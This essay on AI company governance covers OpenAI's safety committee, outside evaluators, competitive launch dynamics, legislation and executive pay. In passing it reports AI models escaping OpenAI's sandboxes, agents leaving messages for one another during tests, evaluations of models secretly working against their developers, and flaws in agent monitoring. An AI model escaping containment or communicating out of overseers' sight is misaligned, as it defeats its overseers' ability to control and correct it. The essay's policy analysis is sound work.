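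OpenAI does estimate the severity and probability of some harms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Such estimates help a company decide where to look for danger, but they are probably too uncertain to weigh against revenue.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over three years. He called these numbers subjective beliefs and did not claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates. They also cover AI development in general, so a board could not apply them to a single launch. In the invented example, a change from 0.4% to 0.6% reverses the decision, and experts on AI risk disagree by far more than that.

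### When a gate does harm

A gate can also hold back models that should be released. If the model's true risk were 0.1%, a two-month delay would cost $5 billion to prevent expected harm of $1 billion. If the gate delays every model by two months, the company gains a net $5 billion on each model with a 1% risk and loses a net $4 billion on each model with a 0.1% risk. The gate then pays for itself only if more than four in nine models have the 1% risk.

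That is a demanding condition, but much of the delay it causes comes from starting the tests late. If independent testers work on the model while it is still training, a safe model may be ready to launch on time, and only dangerous ones have to wait. This makes OpenAI's plan for safety documents during training more sensible, and the documents would also give the committee something to read more than a few days before launch.

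The choice of threshold matters as much as the timing. A threshold that is too strict stops useful models over trivial risks, but one that is too lax may be worse than none, because managers can treat a pass as permission to release the model and stop looking for risks. The committee can halt a model that has passed OpenAI's thresholds, which is a sensible protection against this. It also means the committee still has to use its judgement.

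Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review by lawyers at two advocacy groups, found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework named no safeguards for models with Critical capability, its threshold for the most dangerous models. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model got that far, but it designated its model Astra as Critical in cyber operations without having done so. Its staff then had to decide which precautions were enough when they already had the model and wanted to use it, a situation a gate should prevent. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework.

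Competition from a less careful rival is a harder problem. Suppose that in the original example a two-month delay raises the chance that a rival's model causes the disaster by 0.8 percentage points. The delay still removes the company's own 1% risk, but it adds $8 billion of expected harm from the rival's model.

| Situation | Expected cost of releasing now | Expected cost of waiting two months | Cheaper choice |
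| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own risk 1% | $10 billion | $5 billion | Wait |
| Own risk 0.1% | $1 billion | $5 billion | Release |
| Own risk 1%, waiting adds 0.8 points of risk from a rival | $10 billion | $13 billion | Release |

OpenAI's committee should decide the last case differently from an ordinary board, which counts everything. Its members may not consider the $5 billion of lost revenue, but they may consider the rival's model because the mission concerns all of humanity, not only OpenAI's customers. A delay lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.8%, so they should still hold the model back. They should release it only if waiting would add more than 1 percentage point to the risk from the rival, whereas an ordinary board would release it at half a point.

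This reasoning requires an estimate of how dangerous the rival is, which the committee would probably get from the people who want to launch. The evidence for the rival's danger should therefore meet the same standard as the evidence for the company's own safety. Otherwise, the people who want to launch can avoid the safety review by claiming that a rival is dangerous.

In its charter, a statement of principles that the company must publish, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any project that shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The promise doesn't cover what OpenAI should do about a careless rival.

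A delay puts a developer at less of a disadvantage if its competitors also have safety gates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development as a feature that such policies share. These commitments apply if a dangerous capability emerges before the right safeguards are ready. However, a committee can rely on them only if it can tell whether competitors keep them.

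### Who sits on the committee

Critics of the committee have mostly accepted its formal powers but questioned whether its members are independent enough to use them. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Directors who approved a launch at the company could therefore have to review it for the Foundation. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had joined both boards that summer, ran companies that were significant customers of OpenAI.

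OpenAI can reply that the overlap should not matter on safety questions, since directors must consider only the mission in either role. Shared directors also know the business well and hear about launches directly. The memorandum requires them to take annual training in their duties to each board, but the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers provide it. The Foundation therefore depends on the company to explain how its directors should stay independent of the company.

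The training may help directors who are confused about their duties, but few are likely to be. They are more likely to find it hard to look afresh at a product they have spent months helping to plan.

Both attorneys general asked that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve only the Foundation. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not designated one. Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's trust, announced on 9 September that he was joining the Foundation's board and the committee.

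If Christiano stays off the company's board, he meets Delaware's version of the condition, because the Foundation will have two directors who do not serve the company. California's memorandum instead calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this seems to mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. It would be odd to reject a newcomer who is more independent than the existing directors, but someone could use the difference in wording to dispute OpenAI's compliance.

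Christiano has more technical knowledge than any current Anthropic trustee. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also said that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices. A member with these views is less likely than most to accept an optimistic summary.

Christiano's experience could also create conflicts of interest. METR, which now assesses OpenAI's models, began as a team at his Alignment Research Center. He could reasonably step aside when the committee judges METR's work, but the committee would then lose one of the people best able to understand it. He does not mention recusals in his statement. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing a rule on when members must withdraw and who replaces them.

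The Foundation also has a financial interest. After the restructuring it held about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). By September 2026 the stake was worth almost $200 billion. If a delay reduced the company's value by $5 billion, the Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion, which is more than the $1 billion minimum it planned in March to spend over the next year.

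This money pays for charity and does not go to the committee's members, but they may still hesitate to reduce it, particularly if the Foundation has already promised grants. The mission-only rule helps because the Foundation is itself a stockholder, so the rule bars them from considering its financial interest in a safety decision. Anthropic avoids the problem more simply by giving its trust a share with no economic rights.

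Another critic, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control of the company was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since testified that the committee formally asked for two delays, so this criticism now looks too strong.

### What the committee can find out

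The committee's members each spend only a few days a month on its work, so they cannot check many of the test results in a frontier model's safety evidence, which can number in the thousands. They need staff who can read the evidence, repeat any test that looks suspicious and tell them what the summary left out.

Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grant programmes. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. But the nonprofit is supposed to check the company's safety decisions, and his answer fits poorly with that.

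The Foundation already has the legal means to fix this. Under the memorandum, the company must give it the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could ask for ten engineers and access to unreleased models. But borrowed engineers would expect to return to the company and might avoid offending their future managers. Permanent staff whom the Foundation hired and promoted would be more independent.

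Kolter's right to information is also limited to what the company's directors receive, including any additional safety information they are given. If managers do not tell the directors about a failed test, this right does not entitle him to hear about it. It is not publicly known whether managers told the committee about the earlier escapes from OpenAI's sandboxes before the Hugging Face attack.

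The company's safety staff produce most of the committee's evidence, so changes to their teams affect the committee too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the group that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, while OpenAI said that the team remained. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the committee had no team of its own that could have taken over the work.

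Outside assessors could fill part of this gap. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations access to internal models, data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. How much this helps the committee depends on who receives the findings. One of the four, Goodfire, works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings. A report sent directly to committee members is more useful for a gate than evidence that reaches them only after managers have discussed and summarised it.

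### What counts as a safety issue

The mission-only rule and the committee's right of approval both apply to "safety and security", but OpenAI has not published how it interprets the phrase. It clearly covers releasing a model that can write cyberattacks. It is less clear whether it covers the size of the next training run, a contract with the military or a change that makes a model cheaper but harder to monitor. If these count as ordinary business decisions, directors may weigh them against revenue, and the committee may never see them.

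An earlier update by Not For Private Gain notes that the attorneys general count all actions and decisions of the committee's members as safety and security issues. This definition is somewhat circular, but it could help the committee, because its members can consider only the mission when they answer any question they take up. However, it does not require managers to bring questions to the committee.

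One reason to leave the phrase open is that nobody drafting a list in 2023 would have thought to include AI agents that leave messages for one another during a test. Another is that a precise definition would invite managers to design projects that fall just outside it. But guardians with a vague mandate can take up causes that investors never expected, as Fried and Reiter warn in their account of Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI could reduce both dangers by publishing examples of decisions that always go to the committee, while allowing its members to add others.

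Two documents that OpenAI has not published may contain more of the answer. The contract between the Foundation and the company sets out the approval right, and a September 2024 resolution defines the committee's authority. The California Attorney General was to receive the contract promptly, so at least one outsider should be able to compare the committee's conduct with the contract's terms.

Attorneys general are important to this structure because they can take OpenAI's commitments, which are set out in a memorandum, to a San Francisco court. At Anthropic, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the directors balance competing interests. But attorneys general have many other duties and limited technical knowledge, and voters may replace them with people who care less about AI.

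The same official has since sued OpenAI over its safety record. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, names the Foundation as well as the company and alleges that OpenAI put growth before safety. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state sued under its unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, so a judge could decide the case without interpreting the mission-only rule.

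### Making safety committees compulsory

OpenAI accepted these terms because two officials could have blocked its restructuring. A company that starts as an ordinary corporation never has to make such a bargain. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose amending corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at every AI startup.

The two law professors made this proposal after studying OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They think the companies' unusual structures are full of conflicts, and ask whether founders who write a public purpose into their company's design risk neglecting ordinary good governance. A compulsory committee would make directors clearly responsible for safety without requiring each founder to invent a new kind of company. Competitors would need one too, so a careful developer would have less reason to fear that it alone had to wait.

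A committee is only as independent as the people who choose its members. Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms obtain board seats when they invest in a startup, and use those seats to influence budgets and the choice of managers. If the law required only that a committee exist, a startup could fill it with its investors' directors, who would have the same reason to want a launch as the rest of the board. OpenAI's committee differs because it belongs to a nonprofit whose board investors do not elect.

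A useful law would therefore have to specify who may serve on the committee, what information they receive and whether they can stop a release. American law already sets similar rules for overseeing company accounts. Since 2002, listed companies have needed an audit committee of independent directors, who hire and oversee the outside auditor and can engage their own advisers. But auditors work to detailed accounting standards, and there are no equally settled standards for the safety of AI models.

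The proposed rule for startups would also miss Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which can build equally powerful models. American states write most corporate law, so a company that disliked Delaware's version of the rule could incorporate elsewhere, as SpaceX has done in Texas. A federal rule for any developer above a certain level of computing power would be harder to avoid.

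## The case for outside verification and common rules

A company whose board puts safety first still competes with companies whose boards don't. When the board holds a model back, customers can buy a rival's, and engineers and investors can move to a company that is growing faster. Supporters of outside rules conclude that no board can balance capability, safety and commercial goals alone for long, however well its founders designed it.

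### How a company drifts from its mission

Hart and Zingales expected shareholders to cause amoral drift by selling to a bidder who planned to drop safety precautions. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes a different way this can happen, without a bidder or a stock-market listing.

The founders distrust the profit motive, so they begin by taking power away from shareholders. But the company needs scarce engineers and a great deal of computing power, and because it is young and cannot afford them in cash, it pays partly in shares. An employee on a salary usually prefers a stable employer, because she earns nothing extra if a risk succeeds and could lose her job if it fails. Shares give her a reason to want the risk. She also has more power than an ordinary shareholder, because the company cannot work without people like her. If the directors restrain the business, its engineers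 and suppliers can threaten to leave, and the directors have to give way or lose the company.

The chapter interprets the failed dismissal of Altman in this way. During the crisis, investors were backing out of buying employees' shares and considering whether to value OpenAI at zero. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to the whole staff and helped negotiate Altman's return. Three months later, in February 2024, employees were able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

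The chapter concedes that this is speculation. Many employees may simply have trusted Altman, or thought that the directors had explained themselves badly. Loyalty and money pushed them in the same direction, so the episode can't show which mattered more.

A developer could avoid creating such powerful shareholders by borrowing money and paying its staff in cash. *Amoral Drift* discusses two unusual kinds of debt for this purpose. The company would not have to repay the first kind if it met its social goals. The second would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's holding. It would be difficult to find lenders who would accept these terms on the scale that AI requires. Staff and investors who doubt the warnings about AI can also choose a less careful company that offers them more. *Amoral Drift* therefore advises citizens who take the risks seriously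 not to leave the problem to private arrangements.

### Two boards and one launch date

A simple game shows how competition can lead two boards to be less careful than both would prefer. Suppose two developers each have a new model and can launch it now or wait six weeks to finish the safety tests. If they launch at the same time, each earns $10 billion before any losses from accidents.

If one company launches and the other waits, the first takes $2 billion of sales from the second. The second loses another $3 billion because some of its engineers and investors leave for the leader. Each untested launch reduces the expected value of both companies by $3 billion, since a serious accident would turn customers and legislators against the whole industry.

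The table gives the value to one company, in billions of dollars. The last column adds a rule that penalises an early launch by an expected $3 billion.

| If the rival | Waiting | Launching now | Launching now under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waits | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Launches now | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Without the rule, a board should wait if its rival waits, and launch if its rival launches. Both companies are much better off if both wait, but neither board can safely wait unless it trusts the other. If *q* is the probability that the rival waits, waiting is the better choice when

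10q + 2(1 − q) > 9q + 4(1 − q),

that is, when *q* is above two-thirds. This becomes harder to satisfy as competitors multiply. If a company has four rivals and each independently waits with a probability of 90%, the chance that all four wait is only 66%.

If each board in this example could confirm that the other company was still testing, both would wait without any threat of a fine. A public promise is less useful, because a company that intends to launch early also gains from persuading its rival to wait. Verification by someone with access to both companies would give the boards a better reason to trust each other.

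Waiting alone is costly because the board loses $3 billion in staff and investors. Without that loss, waiting alone would be worth 5, more than the 4 from launching, so each board would wait whatever its rival did. Anthropic's chief executive thinks staff can reward caution instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His evidence comes from his own company's recruitment, but it bears on the size of the loss. In this game, each board would still wait whatever its rival did if the loss were below $1 billion.

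Information is not enough when most of the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose an untested launch costs each company only $1 billion. Launching is then worth $11 billion, compared with $10 billion for waiting, if the rival waits, and $8 billion compared with $4 billion if the rival launches. Both boards therefore launch, and each company gets $8 billion instead of the $10 billion it would have had if both had waited. Only a penalty can change this. The expected penalty has to exceed $4 billion to make waiting the better choice whatever the rival does, compared with $2 billion in the original example. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, so a large fine achieves little if outsiders cannot inspect the company.

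Real developers compete repeatedly, so they have more chances to build trust than players in a single game, but they seem to face the same uncertainty. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and a later InfoCom report, both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed work on new models, and OpenAI complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. Competitors who privately agreed on launch dates could also break antitrust law. A rule made or approved by government would carry less of that risk.

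### What laws require of directors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and its use of outside assessors, but the law largely leaves both to the company.

The law's most useful provision for directors requires the company to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and to share their reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Directors can therefore learn of a danger even if an executive would rather not tell them. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to change a decision worth billions.

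New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework. It will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Illinois legislators included outside audits in SB 315. An audit can test whether a company does what it has promised, which a published framework cannot show.

Congress is considering a stricter version of these ideas. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes the Frontier Act, a bill that would require larger developers to have an annual independent audit of their compliance and publish quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verifier.

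The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell general-purpose models there. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. Meta declined to sign when the code appeared in 2025.

The code specifies who inside a company is responsible for severe risks in more detail than the American laws do. Signatories assign oversight to a board committee or another independent body. Executives in charge of research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates, and a separate executive with no research or product duties monitors how they manage those risks. An internal or external auditor provides assurance. This division makes it less likely that directors will hear about the dangers of a launch only from the person who wants it. The code also calls for outside evaluations of models, with exceptions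 for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators.

Other governments are moving towards binding rules on verification. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would require developers to allow independent evaluation and that a regulator would enforce this, but the government published no draft law or start date, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). In Britain, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop among the gaps in the country's rules.

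### The White House accord

The American government's main agreement with the developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft was not among the signatories. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised to create:

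- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find

The last promise gives directors direct access to the auditors, which many boards would otherwise have to ask for. But the accord does not specifically give the committee power to stop a release. The committee's independence will also depend on who elects the directors, and at Meta and xAI's parent, a single shareholder can choose them all.

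National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no technical standards for audits. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could still punish a company for breaking a public promise.

The accord is weakest as a solution to the game between developers. The auditor reports to the company's own board committee, and no one is required to publish the findings, so directors may learn more about their own company but will learn little about whether a rival is waiting.

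### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer, with access to its models, data and staff. They can find out more than auditors who read documents from outside. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people from METR received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of its model designs.

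METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few defined categories, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Only METR has these terms. Evaluators on Anthropic's middle tier receive less information but can also publish freely. Those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

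Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. The six will have to read a sample of the documents. If three documents reveal a serious problem and the evaluators read one document in twenty at random, they will miss all three 86% of the time. Conversations with staff can greatly improve these odds, because an engineer can tell an evaluator which documents to read.

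OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors date from 16 November. Depending on the task, they give the assessors access to resources such as unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and researchers. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, collected the terms, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes further restrictions.

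| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run; OpenAI calls this narrower than METR's own proposal |
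| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by examining the inside of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.

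Critics say these agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. He also quotes three former safety researchers who consider the terms a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI had dismissed all three, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Their dismissals may make their former colleagues more careful about what they tell an assessor.

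OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. Companies have a legitimate worry about secrecy, since an evaluator who works at several developers could carry valuable ideas from one to another. But this is a better reason to limit access to particular secrets than to let OpenAI choose which employees assessors speak to. On the terms published so far, Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to employee-like access, while OpenAI's agreements do not.

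Even limited access can be useful. In a pilot at OpenAI that summer, outside researchers found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary.

### Proposals for common limits

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of both companies proposed industry-wide limits. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also proposes a pause of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successors. The pause would give people time to study the model, so that AI systems could not improve one another faster than anyone could follow.

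His last principle ties the pace of development to progress on safeguards. The authorities could block the training or use of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without comparable improvements in safety. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could add stricter rules.

Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait of its own. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a new model that advances the frontier may not work on future models for 14 days, except in safety research. The game would predict this difference between 14 days and 60, because a company can accept a short delay alone but will accept a long one only if its rivals have to wait too. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called even a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers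 are rarely more than a few months apart.

A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before their models crossed each set threshold, and the thresholds could rise as safety techniques improved. They argued that common standards would keep the more careful companies from falling behind. They did not settle who would enforce the limits.

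A shared limit also needs a measure that outsiders can check. OpenAI favours perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text, along with other tests. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would score lower. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its models' results, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code. Until outsiders can verify such results, a rival could claim to be below the limit and nobody could contradict it.

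The developers may create a body to do some of this work. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* reports that the body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and could start work by early 2027. It would turn the companies' safety promises into testable standards. The three companies were still discussing whether the body would also test models.

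The proposed AI body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers. Brokerage firms generally have to belong to it by law, and it can fine or expel them. An AI body that companies could leave at will would have much less influence over a board that wanted to launch a product.

### Objections to auditors and common rules

An auditor paid by the developer it audits has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit firm expects to earn $50 million from a developer over five years, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. The report would then cost the firm $20 million on average. If leniency carries a 10% risk of a scandal that would cost the firm $100 million, its average cost is only $10 million, so the firm does better by being lenient. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal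 News Network commentary by an auditor, warns that careless firms will undercut those that do the work properly unless the accord gains rules for auditors.

The Cato Institute sees an advantage in letting developers choose their own auditors, because this avoids government licensing and its usual faults. Licensing could be slow in a field with so few qualified people, but a board can reduce the conflict of interest without it. The independent committee, rather than management, could choose the auditor, give it a fixed term and publish the reasons for any early dismissal.

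Evaluators who take no money from a developer still depend on it for access. OpenAI's agreements last for weeks or months, so an assessor who wants to return has some reason to avoid offending the company. A law that guaranteed access would remove this pressure. Until then, outsiders need to know how thorough each audit was. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework that defines four levels of assurance to show this. The framework comes from AVERI, a group led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI.

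Common rules can also protect the companies that helped write them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says Amodei's plan would let established developers write the rules and shut out competitors who cannot afford as many lawyers. He adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop a model.

The cost of complying does fall more heavily on smaller companies. An audit regime that cost $50 million a year would take about a tenth of the revenue of a company just above California's $500 million threshold, but less than a thousandth of Anthropic's annualized revenue, based on its latest quarter. Thresholds protect the smallest startups, and fees that rose with revenue could protect companies just above the threshold. If Amodei's waiting period applied only to models that advanced the frontier, it might even help challengers by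 slowing the leader while they caught up. The worry about officials is harder to answer. A power to stop models needs published criteria and a right of appeal, or a government could use it against a company it disliked.

Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers a ban infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. This dispute is largely about verification across borders. An American board cannot rely on an American rule to restrain a Chinese developer, which is one reason Amodei combines his proposed rules with tighter export controls.

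Directors may rely on a passed audit, as they may on a passed safety threshold, instead of using their own judgement. Under the accord, auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with controls that work as intended but are far too weak for a new model. The more an audit protects directors in court, the more tempted they will be to rely on it alone. Amodei's proposal addresses part of this problem by leaving companies liable for harm even if they have followed every rule. Directors can address another part by asking the auditor which dangers it did not examine, and by deciding themselves whether to release a model while those remain untested.

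## Whether executive pay can carry safety

An auditor can tell directors that a safety control is weak, but the executives who must fix it still gain most when the share price rises. To change this, a board can tie part of their bonuses to safety, or make their pay depend less on performance of any kind.

Supporters of safety bonuses argue that executives attend to whatever raises their pay. Setting a target also forces directors to write down what they mean by safety and check each year whether the company met the target. With flat pay, ambitious people may work less hard or leave for a company that offers more. Companies compete hard for staff, and Fortune (2026) found Anthropic offering some software engineers base salaries of up to $405,000.

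Opponents reply that most measures of safety are poor, and that executives will improve their scores instead of safety. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best contract pays smaller bonuses for both revenue and safety when the measure of safety is noisy. *Implicit versus explicit contracting in executive compensation for environmental and social performance* (2024) describes a middle course from contract theory. A bonus formula works when a company can measure performance precisely. Otherwise, directors do better to judge the year's work afterwards, though executives then have to trust them to judge fairly.

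### Evidence from factories and nursing homes

The multitask theory concerns work that an employer cannot see, and researchers usually cannot see it either. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments that solved this problem with secret inspectors. The experiments ran between 2009 and 2012 in five factories in Fujian, on China's south-eastern coast, with 126 workers who did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarms. The factories counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5% of it for quality and did not record who had made a faulty piece, so a careless worker ran almost no risk. The secret inspectors checked every piece and noted who had made it.

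After a baseline period, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every piece above an hourly target, usually for one day. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. The target was about 24% above average output, and the bonus came to roughly 40% of base pay.

Output was 16.2% higher with the bonus than with the encouraging letter, and the defect rate was 72.4% higher. The effect was concentrated in factories that normally paid a flat hourly wage, where output rose by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced only 3.7% more, and their defect rate did not change significantly.

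Whether such a bonus is worthwhile depends on what a defect costs. A flat-wage worker who makes 100 pieces an hour, 4 of them faulty, would make 129 with the bonus, about 10 of them faulty. The factory gains 23 good pieces and 6 bad ones. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, it comes out ahead unless a bad piece costs nearly four times what a good one earns. A faulty clock probably doesn't cost that much, but a dangerous AI model could cost far more than a safe one earns.

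The work was simple and the workers knew that the bonus was temporary, so these percentages do not carry over to executives. The contrast between flat-wage and piece-rate workers is more useful, although the researchers did not decide which factories paid which way. It suggests that a new bonus does the most damage when people previously had no financial stake in output. A founder with billions of dollars in shares is more like a piece-rate worker. Her shares already give her a strong reason to raise revenue, so a bonus for raising it would change her behaviour little.

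Workers also seem to protect quality when someone checks it. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, Hossain and List offered bonuses for output when managers could see the quality of the work, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues mention American windscreen fitters on piece rates, who had to replace faulty windscreens at their own cost. A board may therefore be able to protect safety work by finding out who did it and how well, without paying a bonus for it.

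Organisations respond to partial measurement too. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) studied American nursing homes after the government began to publish scores for some aspects of their care. The homes improved on the aspects with published scores and got worse on the others. Lu found no evidence that they had cut resources for quality, which suggests that they moved effort from one aspect to another.

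The government had not offered these homes a bonus, but demand became more sensitive to the published scores, which gave the homes a commercial reason to raise their scores. Customers also compare the benchmark scores that AI developers publish, so a board that removes capability from its bonus plan removes only part of the incentive to pursue it.

### Injuries and reported injuries

Industrial companies have much more experience with safety bonuses than AI developers do. In a survey of large American companies, EHS Daily Advisor (2015) found that the most common safety measure in executive pay was the rate of recordable injuries, roughly those that need more than first aid.

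*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety* reports fewer injuries at companies that tie managers' pay to workplace safety, and more injuries where bonuses respond strongly to performance. This is a correlation, and companies that already care about safety may be more likely to adopt safety bonuses. The paper also reports that injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards after a 2002 reform, and that boards with a new majority of independent directors became less likely to include safety in pay contracts. Independent directors may know less about the work or focus more on short-term earnings.

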